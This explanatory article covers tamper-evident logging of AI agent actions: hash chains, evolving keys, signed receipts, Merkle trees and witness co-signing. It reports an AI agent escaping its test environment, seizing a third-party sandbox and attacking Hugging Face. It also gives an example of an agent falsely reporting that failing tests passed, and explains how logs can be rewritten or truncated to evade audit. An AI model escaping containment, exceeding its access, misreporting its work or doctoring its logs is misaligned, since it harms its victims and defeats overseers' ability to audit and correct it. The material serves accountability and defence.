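# Tamper-evident logs of AI agent actions across several recorders

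## Logs of AI agents and what tamper evidence means

A tamper-evident log is a series of records that lets a later reader detect whether anyone has changed it. Much of the recent interest in such logs comes from AI agents, which are AI models that run programs, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf. When people disagree afterwards about what an agent did, the log of its actions is often the only evidence. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) points out that engineers also read these logs to find the step at which a task went wrong, and that regulations increasingly require them.

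### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to work out what an AI agent had done inside their systems without a full log of its actions. OpenAI had been running the agent in an internal test of how well its models find and exploit software flaws. The agent broke out of its test environment, gained administrator rights on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) at a third-party provider, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

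Most of what Hugging Face could learn about the agent's side of the attack came from that sandbox. While its staff were fighting the intrusion, they retrieved "some of the agent logs" from it, according to the company's timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026). The timeline's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), doesn't give the percentage of logs retrieved. The agent had also split up and encrypted its payloads, and the investigators deciphered most but not all of them. By matching the retrieved logs against their own platform logs, they reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (17,613 in Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack).

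That figure counts only the actions that the investigators recovered, so it is a lower bound on the actions the agent took. An earlier post, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), mentions tens of thousands of automated actions and, in the same sentence, a log of more than 17,000 events. When the company wrote that post on 16 July, it did not yet know which model had attacked it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident later named an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported number of attackers also changed. Hugging Face's timeline describes "the agent" throughout, while METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 agents in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that had found a way to message one another.

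The agent had administrator rights on the machine where the retrieved logs were stored, and such rights are normally enough to edit or delete any file. Evidence that the logs were genuine therefore had to come from outside that machine. In this case, it could come from their agreement with logs that Hugging Face had kept itself.

### Agents, harnesses and operators

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a program around it, the *harness*, carries out what its output requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each, and it replies with a structured request to use one of them, called a *tool call*. The harness executes the call and passes the result back, and the model takes it into account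 in its next reply. Tools can include file operations, database queries, browsers and companies' web services.

The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and its infrastructure. It chooses the model and tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials. The user who requested the task and the owner of the service that receives the agent's request may be separate from the operator, which is one reason disputes arise.

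The harness usually also writes the log. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found no other writer in any of them. A *record* is one entry describing one event, and a *log* is an ordered series of records from one writer.

The harness is not the only place from which someone could watch an agent, though. Its activity crosses several *channels*:

- model requests and replies, which travel between the harness and whoever serves the model;
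- tool calls, which the harness carries out;
- operating-system processes, which start when the agent runs a command, and the files they read and write;
- network traffic, for anything that leaves the machine;
- the services at the far end, such as a database or a payment provider, many of which keep logs of their own.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a paper on evidence from agent runs, also lists the memory that some agents consult and the messages they exchange with other agents.

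A *recorder* is a program or device that observes one channel and writes its log. Dai and colleagues note that any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so recorders outside the harness can observe both points. What a recorder can log depends on its channel. A network recorder may log that the harness opened an encrypted connection to a database, but not which row changed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that even a full history of tool calls may show that a message was sent without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the sending. Developers mostly designed these traces for debugging, and a trace that is complete for that purpose can still be a poor basis for deciding who was responsible.

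### Five events and four recorders

A small example shows most of the problems. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program and update a database. The model sends a request to run the program's tests, and the test process returns exit code 1. A program returns an exit code when it finishes, and by convention 0 means success and any other number means failure. The model then sends a request to change a database row, and the database accepts the change. Finally, the model reports to the user that the tests passed.

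Four recorders log the agent's actions: the harness, a proxy (which relays traffic between the harness and the model and keeps a copy), an operating-system recorder on the machine where the tests run, and the database service.

| Event | Harness | Proxy on model traffic | Operating-system recorder | Database service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks to run the tests | Sees it | Sees it | Sees only the process that then starts | Sees nothing |
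| Test process ends with exit code 1 | Sees it | Sees what the harness reports to the model | Sees it | Sees nothing |
| Model asks to change a database row | Sees it | Sees it | Sees nothing | Sees only the request that then arrives |
| Database accepts the change | Sees the reply | Sees what the harness reports to the model | Sees a network connection at most | Sees it |
| Model tells the user that the tests passed | Sees it | Sees it | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |

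Only the harness observes all five events, which makes its log the most useful and also the hardest to check. The proxy's log is a good check on the model's own words but not on the exit code. If the harness wrongly reported "exit code 0" to the model, the proxy would copy that error accurately, and only the operating-system recorder would hold a record that contradicts it. The proxy also records the closing message as it leaves the model, which may differ from what the harness shows the user.

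That closing message is false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* calls this "overselling", a term it uses for messages that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is in a better state than the evidence in the transcript supports, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. A record of the message is still accurate if it reproduces what the model wrote. To show that the message is false, someone has to produce a record of the exit code, preferably one that neither the model nor the harness could have influenced.

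### Hashes, keyed codes and signatures

Tamper-evident logs use a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the *hash*, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. A hash function $H$ takes a record $m$ of any length and returns its hash $H(m)$, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing "exit code 1" to "exit code 0" gives a hash that looks unrelated. Because there are more possible records than hashes, some different records must share a hash, but with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find them. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source logger for agents that stores in each record the hash of the previous one, forming a hash chain. Editing one record therefore breaks the match with everything after it.

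A hash involves no secret, so anyone who can change both a record and its stored hash can replace the hash with one that matches the altered record. A *keyed authentication code* adds a secret key $k$. The writer stores $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$ next to the record $m$, and someone without $k$ cannot compute the right code for an altered version. However, checking the code takes the same key, so everyone who can check a record can also forge one. Although this hardly matters between two machines in one company, it matters a lot in a dispute between the company and a customer, because neither side can prove to a judge which of them produced the code.

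A *digital signature* uses two keys. The writer computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m)$ with a private key $sk$, and anyone who has the matching public key $pk$ can check the signature by running $\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(m, \sigma)$. The public key does not help anyone forge a signature, so a valid signature ties a record to whoever holds the private key. That holder can still sign a different version of the same record later.

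A *seal* is a hash chain, keyed code or signature that the writer of a log computes over that log. A seal can make the log *tamper-evident*, meaning that a change leaves a trace that a check will find. This is weaker than *tamper-proof*, which would mean that nobody can change the log at all. A log on a machine that the operator controls cannot be tamper-proof, because the operator can always wipe the disk. To detect tampering, somebody has to run the check and compare the log with something that the tamperer could not also change. If the record of the exit code fails its check, the reader learns that it differs from what the writer sealed. The check does not restore the original value, which may be gone, and the mismatch does not identify who caused it or even rule out a failing disk.

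### What can go wrong, and who can cause it

"Tampering" covers several different faults, and a design that catches one of them may miss the rest. In the example they look like this:

- A record changes later. A week after the run, someone edits "exit code 1" to "exit code 0".
- The end of the log disappears. Someone deletes the last three records, and the log now stops at the failed test, with no sign that the agent went on to change a database row. The records that remain are all genuine.
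- Two readers get two versions. The user receives a log with the failed test in it and an auditor receives one without, and each version is consistent in itself. Cryptographers use the word *equivocation* for this.
- The record is false from the start. The harness writes "exit code 0" at the moment when the tests fail.
- The record never exists. The harness sends the change to the database and writes nothing down.

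Dai and colleagues divide faults more coarsely into omissions, rewrites and fabrications, based on how the record differs from what happened. The timing of a fault also matters, because a seal made on the day of the run can expose an edit made a week later, but a record that was false when the harness wrote it will still have a valid seal.

An agent can edit its own records if its tools have write access to the log files. The harness controls what gets recorded, and it can damage the log without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues describe a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

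The operator can cause every fault on the list, since it controls the harness, the storage and usually the keys. It may also be a party to the dispute and stand to lose from an accurate log. An intruder who takes over the operator's machines gains much the same powers, but only from that moment on, so a design may still be able to protect records made before the break-in. These roles can overlap. At Hugging Face, the agent was the intruder, and the machine holding the agent's logs belonged to neither its operator nor its victim. A claim that a log is tamper-evident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these faults a check would reveal and which of these parties the check would work against.

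People who design such logs hold four different views on where trust in them should come from. Some think it is enough for the writer to seal its own log well. Others think the log's fingerprint has to go to a *witness*, a party outside the operator's control, so that the operator cannot quietly replace the log later. A third group relies on several independent recorders, like the four in the example, which bind their logs together so that changing one contradicts the others. A fourth group relies on a physical device at the point of capture, arguing that a record is only as good as the instrument that made it.

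## Sealing a log with hash chains, keys and signatures

The simplest way to make a log tamper-evident is to have its writer, usually the harness, seal each record as it is written. This needs no network connection or second party, so it works on an isolated machine and in a company that keeps all data about its agents in-house. Sealing is also fast. Sharif (2026) estimates in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposal for a common log format, that hashing a record takes about a hundredth of a millisecond and signing it takes one or two milliseconds.

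The commercial argument for a seal is that customers can test it. Help Net Security notes that when a customer's security team asks what an agent did with its data, it gets a paragraph the vendor wrote about itself. With a sealed log, the team instead gets a file it can check without the vendor's permission. Brian Kuan, who wrote the logger halo-record, told the site that vendors volunteer for this "because it closes deals". A modest seal also catches ordinary faults, such as a failing disk, a script that rewrites a field by mistake, or an employee who edits one line without knowing that the lines depend on each other.

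### The hash chain

Call the records of the five events $r_1$ to $r_5$, and let $h_0$ be a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. The writer computes a hash for each record from the previous hash and the record itself:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \mathbin{\Vert} r_i)$$

The sign $\Vert$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each record also stores the hash of the previous record, which links the two.

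| Record | Content | Link to the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | Model asks to run the tests | $h_0$ | $h_1 = H(h_0 \mathbin{\Vert} r_1)$ |
| $r_2$ | Test process ends with exit code 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2 = H(h_1 \mathbin{\Vert} r_2)$ |
| $r_3$ | Model asks to change a database row | $h_2$ | $h_3 = H(h_2 \mathbin{\Vert} r_3)$ |
| $r_4$ | Database accepts the change | $h_3$ | $h_4 = H(h_3 \mathbin{\Vert} r_4)$ |
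| $r_5$ | Model tells the user that the tests passed | $h_4$ | $h_5 = H(h_4 \mathbin{\Vert} r_5)$ |

The latest hash, here $h_5$, is the *head* of the log. Writing it out in full shows that it depends on every record:

$$h_5 = H(H(H(H(H(h_0 \mathbin{\Vert} r_1) \mathbin{\Vert} r_2) \mathbin{\Vert} r_3) \mathbin{\Vert} r_4) \mathbin{\Vert} r_5)$$

Suppose someone later replaces $r_2$ with $r_2'$, which gives exit code 0. A reader who recomputes the hash gets $h_2' = H(h_1 \mathbin{\Vert} r_2')$. Record 3 still holds the old $h_2$ as its link, so the chain breaks between records 2 and 3.

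The editor can repair that break by putting $h_2'$ into record 3. This changes record 3's hash to $h_3' = H(h_2' \mathbin{\Vert} r_3)$, which no longer matches the link in record 4. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next record. Repairing records 4 and 5 in the same way gives $h_4'$ and $h_5'$. Record 5 is the last, so no mismatch remains, and the file is a valid chain describing a run in which the tests succeeded. The forgery took four hash computations, and only someone who had kept the old $h_5$ could detect it.

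A plain hash chain therefore reveals changes to part of the file, but not a rewrite of the whole file, which the operator can always carry out. Halo-record's own documentation advertises an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit", but also explains that an operator can delete the records of a bad day and re-seal the chain, leaving it internally consistent.

### Secret keys, and keys that the writer erases

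If the writer adds a keyed code $t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k(h_i)$ to every record, outsiders can no longer make these repairs, because they would need $k$ to produce a code for $h_2'$.

The protection a key adds to a hash chain depends on where the key is kept. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that screens AI agents' plans for editing genomes and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. They note that adding a key makes it possible to detect tampering by an attacker who can write to the log's storage but lacks the key. Their released software signs its approvals with a key held in the same process that does the screening. They say such a key shows that nobody without access to that process has altered an approval, "and nothing stronger". An agent with administrator rights on the machine could take such a key and forge codes from the first record onwards.

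In the late 1990s, cryptographers addressed this problem by having the writer keep changing its key and erase the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the property such a scheme should have. The first version of Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) dates from 1998. Schneier and Kelsey published a complete logging scheme of this kind the same year, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998).

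In outline, the logging machine starts with a key $k_1$ and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record it then does three things:

1. It computes the code $t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(h_i)$ and stores it with the record.
2. It computes the next key, $k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$.
3. It erases $k_i$.

The trusted machine can derive all later keys from $k_1$ and use them to check every code. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so someone who steals the current key can't work out the earlier ones.

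Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after record 3, when it holds $k_4$ but no earlier key. To change exit code 1 to exit code 0, the intruder needs $\mathrm{MAC}_{k_2}(h_2')$, which he can't compute because the machine no longer has $k_2$. The old code $t_2$ is still there, but it is valid for $h_2$, not $h_2'$. This protection of records written before a break-in is called *forward integrity*. It does not protect records 4 and 5, which the intruder can write as he likes. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. They also point out that if the intruder arrives after the machine has written a record but before it has replaced the key, he can change that record too.

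To catch tampering reliably, the trusted machine has to check every code in the log. Schneier and Kelsey let an auditor check a log by sending the trusted machine only the latest hash and its code, because the latest hash covers everything before it. Ma and Tsudik found an attack on this shortcut. The intruder from the example changes record 2, recomputes $h_2'$ and $h_3'$, and leaves the old codes $t_2$ and $t_3$, now wrong, in place. He then adds records 4 and 5 to the altered chain, with correct codes from $k_4$ and $k_5$. An auditor who checks only $t_5$ accepts the log. The trusted machine detects the change when it receives the whole log and checks each code separately, which may be much later.

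Forward integrity also depends on erasing the old keys. The documentation of *waxseal* (2026), a Python package that seals agent logs with evolving keys, says that Python cannot wipe a value from memory. A dishonest operator can cheat more easily by copying $k_1$ on the first day, before the machine erases it, and recomputing every later key at any time. Evolving keys therefore defend against someone who breaks in later, but they do little against the machine's owner unless hardware keeps the keys out of the owner's reach.

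### Signatures that others can check

An operator cannot safely give $k_1$ to a customer, because the customer could then forge codes as well as check them. If the writer signs each hash instead, the customer needs only the public key to check the signatures.

Jason Holt extended the Schneier–Kelsey scheme. According to Ma and Tsudik, his version needs no trusted server to help with checking, and it closes the gap that let an intruder fool an auditor who saw only the latest code. In a mailing-list message that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*, John Kelsey said the change made such logs "far more practical". He also gave the main caveat, that these logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them.

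Signatures help a customer most when they arrive early. If the operator hands over the signed head $h_5$ on the day of the run, it cannot later produce a different log without contradicting its own signature. But if the operator keeps the log until a dispute begins, it can recompute four hashes and sign them again. The new signatures will be valid, but they will prove only that the operator endorses this version.

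### Cutting off the end

Deleting the last records is easier than changing one in the middle. Removing records 3, 4 and 5 from the example leaves $r_1$ and $r_2$, with the correct hashes $h_1$ and $h_2$ and, if the writer used keys, the correct codes $t_1$ and $t_2$. Nothing in the remaining file refers to the deleted records. As Ali and colleagues put it, "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain", so a shortened log looks the same as the log of a shorter run.

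Ma and Tsudik call this a *truncation attack* and show that all the schemes described so far fail to detect it, including Bellare and Yee's, Schneier and Kelsey's, and Holt's. They also think it is the most natural attack for an intruder to try, because the last records before the break-in are the most likely to show how the intruder got in.

One defence against shortening a log is a closing record. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes this record when it closes the log, then erases the current key. An intruder who arrives later cannot shorten the log and add a new closing record, because the key needed to write one no longer exists. This works only for logs that the machine has closed properly. Agents may crash, run out of time or keep running for days, so a missing closing record does not prove that someone shortened the log.

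Sharif's proposed log format has the same problem. It recommends, but does not require, that a session end with a record giving the number of records and a combined hash of the session. It also has monitoring systems add an artificial closing record when an agent terminates abnormally. If someone cut off the end of a log, it would therefore look like the result of a crash. Without signatures, that person could also write a new closing record with a smaller count.

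In Ma and Tsudik's own remedy, the writer folds each record's code into one running total and erases the individual code. To shorten the log to two records, an intruder would need the total as it stood after record 2, which the machine no longer has. He can keep the full log or discard it and start again, but he can't remove only part of it. The drawback is that a reader who wants to check one record has to check them all.

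*Waxseal* instead stores the position of the current key in its key file, and that position only moves forward. If the file is at the key for record 6 but the log ends at record 2, records are missing. This check should work against an intruder who never saw an earlier key file, but an operator who saved a copy of the file after record 2 could restore it to hide the deletion. Catching the operator requires *anchoring* the log's head and record count with an outside party, so that someone else knows how long the log was.

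### Two encodings of one record

A hash function works on bytes, and there are many ways to turn the same record into bytes. Most agent logs use JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. Here are two versions of record 2:

- `{"event":"test_end","exit_code":1}`
- `{"exit_code": 1, "event": "test_end"}`

A program that reads JSON treats the two versions of the record as identical, but their hashes differ because the field order and spacing differ. If the harness writes the first version and a database later returns the second, the log fails its check even though nobody has tampered with it. Designers avoid this with a *canonical* form, a fixed rule that allows exactly one way of writing each record. Halo-record and Sharif's format both use a public rule called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, and Sharif forbids any alternative so that one company's software can check another's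 logs.

Canonical forms don't help when the fields change. The *waxseal* documentation describes a production system whose developers added fields to the set covered by the hash without marking which records used the old set. Every older record then failed verification, and the system reported mass tampering that had not happened. In August 2026, a release of beads, a memory tool for agents, accidentally included a change to its database format. When the developers went back to the previous version, it would not open the newer database, and the only workaround disabled the safety check entirely.

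False alarms like these are a security problem because people who have seen a few of them stop reacting to the real ones. *Waxseal* runs the chain over a small fixed header that contains a hash of the record's content, so changes to the content's format never affect the chain. The header also carries a fingerprint of its own format. If the checking program doesn't recognise the fingerprint, it reports the record as "unverifiable" rather than "broken". Sharif's format is less careful, because it requires a checker to flag any mismatch as tampering, even though the same document lists system crashes and storage corruption among the causes of a broken chain.

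### Halo-record and the draft on agent audit trails

Halo-record is close to the plain hash chain described above. A developer adds it to an agent with one line of Python, and it records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments. It uses no key, so anyone can check the chain, but anyone with write access can also rebuild it.

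It can also take in records from monitoring tools a company already runs, and according to its documentation, each record carries a tag showing how it was collected. That tag matters in a dispute because an imported record may have sat in an ordinary, editable log before it was sealed, while records the logger captured itself were sealed from the start. Kuan told Help Net Security that adoption is early and that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

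Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is more ambitious because it aims to set one format for everybody. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard. Its opening page gives its intended status as standards track, but the IETF's entry for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual submission with no intended status. The August revision expires in February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. Another draft, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), names several concurrent proposals for signed or chained agent records and acknowledges that chaining, signing and offline checking are not new.

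The August revision adds two requirements beyond chaining, one of which concerns timing. The first version allowed a harness to write all its records after the fact, which gave no evidence that a policy check had come before the action. Now every record must state whether the writer made it before, during or after the action. Decisions to refuse an action or pass it to a human must be recorded before execution. Systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must also record, before execution, any action that changes something outside the system, moves money or hands work to another agent. In the example, the harness would write "database change authorised" first and "database accepted the change" afterwards. If it crashed in between, the first record would remain to show that the change may have happened.

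The label is weak evidence of when a record was made, because the record's writer supplies it. In the draft's worked example, one tool call is labeled as recorded before execution, yet the same record gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call finished. The hash chain would still verify. An optional timestamp from an outside service could narrow down when a record existed.

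The other requirement is about who writes the log. Sharif sorts deployments into five trust levels. At the lowest two, the agent may write its own records and should declare that it does. From the third level up, a separate component, such as a gateway that carries all of the agent's traffic, should write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that such a component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is plausible if the concern is the agent, but the operator may have an incentive to omit or alter records, and can configure its own gateway to do so. An appendix to the draft partly addresses this by recommending that a different party, such as an outside auditor, run the permanent copy of the log.

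### Receipts signed by the harness

Detecting the false closing message in the example requires a different use of keys. The harness received exit code 1 from the tests, but the model wrote that they passed. If the harness signs the exit code with a key that the model cannot access, software can compare the model's message with the signed result before the user reads the message.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NABAOS, a system in which the harness creates a *receipt* for each tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some facts extracted from the output, and the time. The harness also adds a keyed code. The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's number, but not the key. It must label each claim in its answer as a direct result, an inference, a report from an outside source, a statement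 that nothing was found, or unsupported, and name the receipt behind it. A checking program then looks up the receipts and compares the claims with them.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. In 1,200 of them he had inserted an error into an otherwise correct answer, with 200 cases for each of six kinds of error. NABAOS caught these shares:

| Inserted error | Share detected |
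|---|---|
| Claims a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Says nothing was found when there were results | 91.3% |
| Gets a fact from the output wrong | 89.1% |
| Gets the number of results wrong | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Cites a source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios, and about 12 milliseconds of extra time per answer. The best alternative he tried, a small classifier trained on features of the answers, detected 68%. The 91% doesn't match the table, where the six rates average about 87% with 200 cases of each kind. Either number would be a large improvement over the alternatives, but both come from errors that Basu inserted himself, and he acknowledges that real ones may be subtler.

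According to the paper, the keyed code protects the number of results, but the printed formula leaves out both that number and the extracted facts. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change "3 results" to "5 results" without invalidating the code, and only a comparison with the original output would reveal the change. The receipts also contain no hash of the previous receipt, so removing one would not break a chain.

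These gaps matter little for Basu's purpose, which was to catch a model that misreports its own work. The model can neither forge receipts nor edit the store. The receipts are much less useful to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator holds the key, cannot safely share it, and can produce a valid receipt for anything. If a tool returns wrong data, the receipt preserves the wrong data, a case Basu explicitly excludes from what the system protects against. If the database signed the receipt itself, a party other than the operator would hold the key.

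## Outside witnesses: timestamps, Merkle trees and public ledgers

The four-step forgery of record 2 worked because everything a reader would check was in the operator's own file. Suppose instead that the operator had emailed the head $h_5$ to an auditor on the evening of the run. A week later, the operator changes record 2 and repairs the chain, which now ends in $h_5'$. The auditor recomputes the chain from the file and sees that $h_5'$ differs from the $h_5$ in his inbox. The operator cannot feasibly find other records that produce $h_5$.

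The auditor had to keep only 32 bytes and did not need to see the log until the dispute. He can tell that the file differs from the log as it was on the evening of the run, but one head does not show which record changed. If the operator had sent him a head after every record, he would find that $h_1$ still matches and $h_2$ does not.

People who favour outside witnesses conclude that a log cannot reliably reveal tampering by its own keeper until someone else holds its head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the keeper is dishonest. A keeper who knows nobody will check a particular head can freely alter the records under it, so a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, however well it is sealed. If the keeper sends the number of records with the head, whoever holds them can also detect that records have been removed from the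 end of the log.

### Linked timestamps

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) took the laboratory notebook as their model. Its numbered, sewn-in pages and regular notary stamps make it hard to backdate an invention. They wanted the same protection for digital files, which anyone can change without leaving a physical trace.

Their first attempt was a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of each document. It has four problems. The service can read the documents, large files take a lot of bandwidth and storage, the service may lose or damage its copy, and it may lie about the date. Sending only a hash solves the first two. The service can solve the third by adding the time to the hash, signing both and returning them to the client, because it then has nothing to store.

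Today's *timestamp authorities* work in much this way, usually through the RFC 3161 protocol, published in 2001. The *NovaFabric* system (2026) seals the evidence from a whole agent run in one package and adds such a timestamp. The reader still has to trust the authority's clock and honesty.

To deal with a dishonest service, Haber and Stornetta linked its certificates together. When client number $id_n$ submits the hash $y_n$ at time $t_n$, the service signs a certificate

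$$C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1}, id_{n-1}, y_{n-1}, H(L_{n-1}))$$

The linking information $L_n$ contains details of the previous request, and the service also tells each client who made the next one. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. A suspicious reader can ask the next client for its certificate and continue along the chain for as long as they like. The service could then cheat only by inventing a chain of certificates so long that the reader gives up checking.

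Their second solution needs no central service. The document's hash determines, through a public random-looking rule, which $k$ clients must sign and date it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clients is dishonest, a forger has to try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ hashes before one selects only dishonest clients. With half the clients dishonest and $k = 20$, that means about a million attempts, and each hash must also come from a plausible document.

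A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining many hashes into one and printing it in a newspaper, since libraries in many places keep copies that nobody can change without being noticed. They also suggested that a company could chain its accounting records and send only the final value for each period to an outside service. Most current proposals for agent logs follow this plan of chaining records internally and sending out only the final value, but the records are of tool calls instead of accounts. The company Surety has used linked timestamps since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), which includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*.

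A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but someone could have written it much earlier. Bayer and colleagues explain that proving a record was made *after* some moment requires it to contain something nobody could have predicted before then. A harness could do this by copying the witness's latest signature into its next record. Timestamps can also become unreliable, because a hash function that is secure today may not be in twenty years. The remedy is to timestamp the document and its old certificate together under a newer method before the old one fails. The 1991 paper proposed renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues correct this, because someone who can find collisions in the old hash function could then substitute a different document.

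### A Merkle tree over eight records

A hash chain makes it awkward to check a single record. To show that record 2 belongs to the head $h_5$, the operator has to produce every later record too, and some of them may contain other customers' data. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the records in pairs.

Suppose the agent carries out another task after the five events, which brings the log to eight records. The writer hashes each record into a leaf, $a_i = H(0 \mathbin{\Vert} r_i)$. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together, $H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} \text{left} \mathbin{\Vert} \text{right})$, and repeats this until only one hash remains, $T_8$, which is the head of the log.

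```
                        T8
                /                \
           n1-4                    n5-8
          /     \                 /     \
      n1-2       n3-4         n5-6       n7-8
      /  \       /  \         /  \       /  \
     a1   a2    a3   a4      a5   a6    a7   a8
```

The digits 0 and 1 keep leaves and inner nodes apart, so nobody can pass off an inner node as a record.

A reader who holds $T_8$ wants to know whether "exit code 1" is really in the log. The operator gives him record 2 and three hashes, $a_1$, $n_{3\text{-}4}$ and $n_{5\text{-}8}$. The reader then works his way up the tree:

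1. $a_2 = H(0 \mathbin{\Vert} r_2)$
2. $n_{1\text{-}2} = H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} a_1 \mathbin{\Vert} a_2)$
3. $n_{1\text{-}4} = H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} n_{1\text{-}2} \mathbin{\Vert} n_{3\text{-}4})$
4. $T_8 = H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} n_{1\text{-}4} \mathbin{\Vert} n_{5\text{-}8})$

If the result equals the head the reader holds, the record is in the log at that position. The altered record $r_2'$ would give a different result. The three hashes are called an *inclusion proof*, and the reader can check them without seeing the other seven records.

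Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs a proof of about twenty hashes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

### Checking a new head against an old one

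Now suppose the auditor received the head $T_5$ on the first evening, when the log had five records, and $T_8$ after the second task. He wants to know whether the operator only added records in between. The operator sends him four hashes, $n_{1\text{-}4}$, $a_5$, $a_6$ and $n_{7\text{-}8}$, and he computes both heads from them:

$$T_5 = H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} n_{1\text{-}4} \mathbin{\Vert} a_5)$$

$$T_8 = H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} n_{1\text{-}4} \mathbin{\Vert} H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} H(1 \mathbin{\Vert} a_5 \mathbin{\Vert} a_6) \mathbin{\Vert} n_{7\text{-}8}))$$

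If both equations hold, the first five records are the same in both logs. If the operator had changed record 2 before computing $T_8$, the new tree would contain a different $n_{1\text{-}4}$, and no set of four hashes would satisfy both equations. This check, called a *consistency proof*, lets the auditor detect the change without reading any records.

The largest use of both proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the genuine website. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same method to the actions of AI agents. A consistency proof connects only the two heads that one reader holds, so the paper goes too far in describing these proofs as a guarantee that a log has not forked into two versions. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the system's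 specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, warns that a log can defeat the audit by showing different views to different clients, so readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### Equivocation and witness co-signing

Suppose the operator equivocates about the test result, giving the user log A with exit code 1 and the auditor log B with exit code 0. As both logs grow, the operator supplies valid consistency proofs for each, so neither reader notices the discrepancy until they compare heads. Two signed heads of the same log with the same length but different values prove the operator's misconduct, because only the operator could have created them.

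One remedy is to make sure that readers compare heads. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients pass every head they receive to auditors, who exchange heads among themselves. Cryptographers call this *gossip*. It is hard to rely on for agent logs because the user and the auditor may not know of each other.

*Witness co-signing* makes the comparison before a reader accepts the head. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the exchange between a log and a witness:

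1. The log sends the witness its new signed head, the length of the log at the last head that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature, compares the stated old length with the one in its own memory and verifies the proof.
3. If everything matches, the witness saves the new head and returns its own signature with the time. If not, it refuses to sign, and it may keep the request as evidence.

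The witness has to compare the old length with the length it last saved, because the operator could otherwise offer a valid proof from an earlier head and start a different branch there. It also has to check and save in one uninterrupted step, or two requests arriving together could cause it to replace the saved length with a shorter one.

In the example, the witness signs $T_5$ for log A. When the operator later submits $T_5'$ for log B, the witness refuses to sign it because it has the same length as $T_5$ but a different hash. An auditor who accepts only co-signed heads therefore rejects log B.

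The operator might take log B to a different witness. Readers can guard against this by agreeing on a list of, say, five witnesses and requiring signatures from any three. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so the operator could get both logs signed only if a shared witness were dishonest or careless. A single witness's signature shows only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting version.

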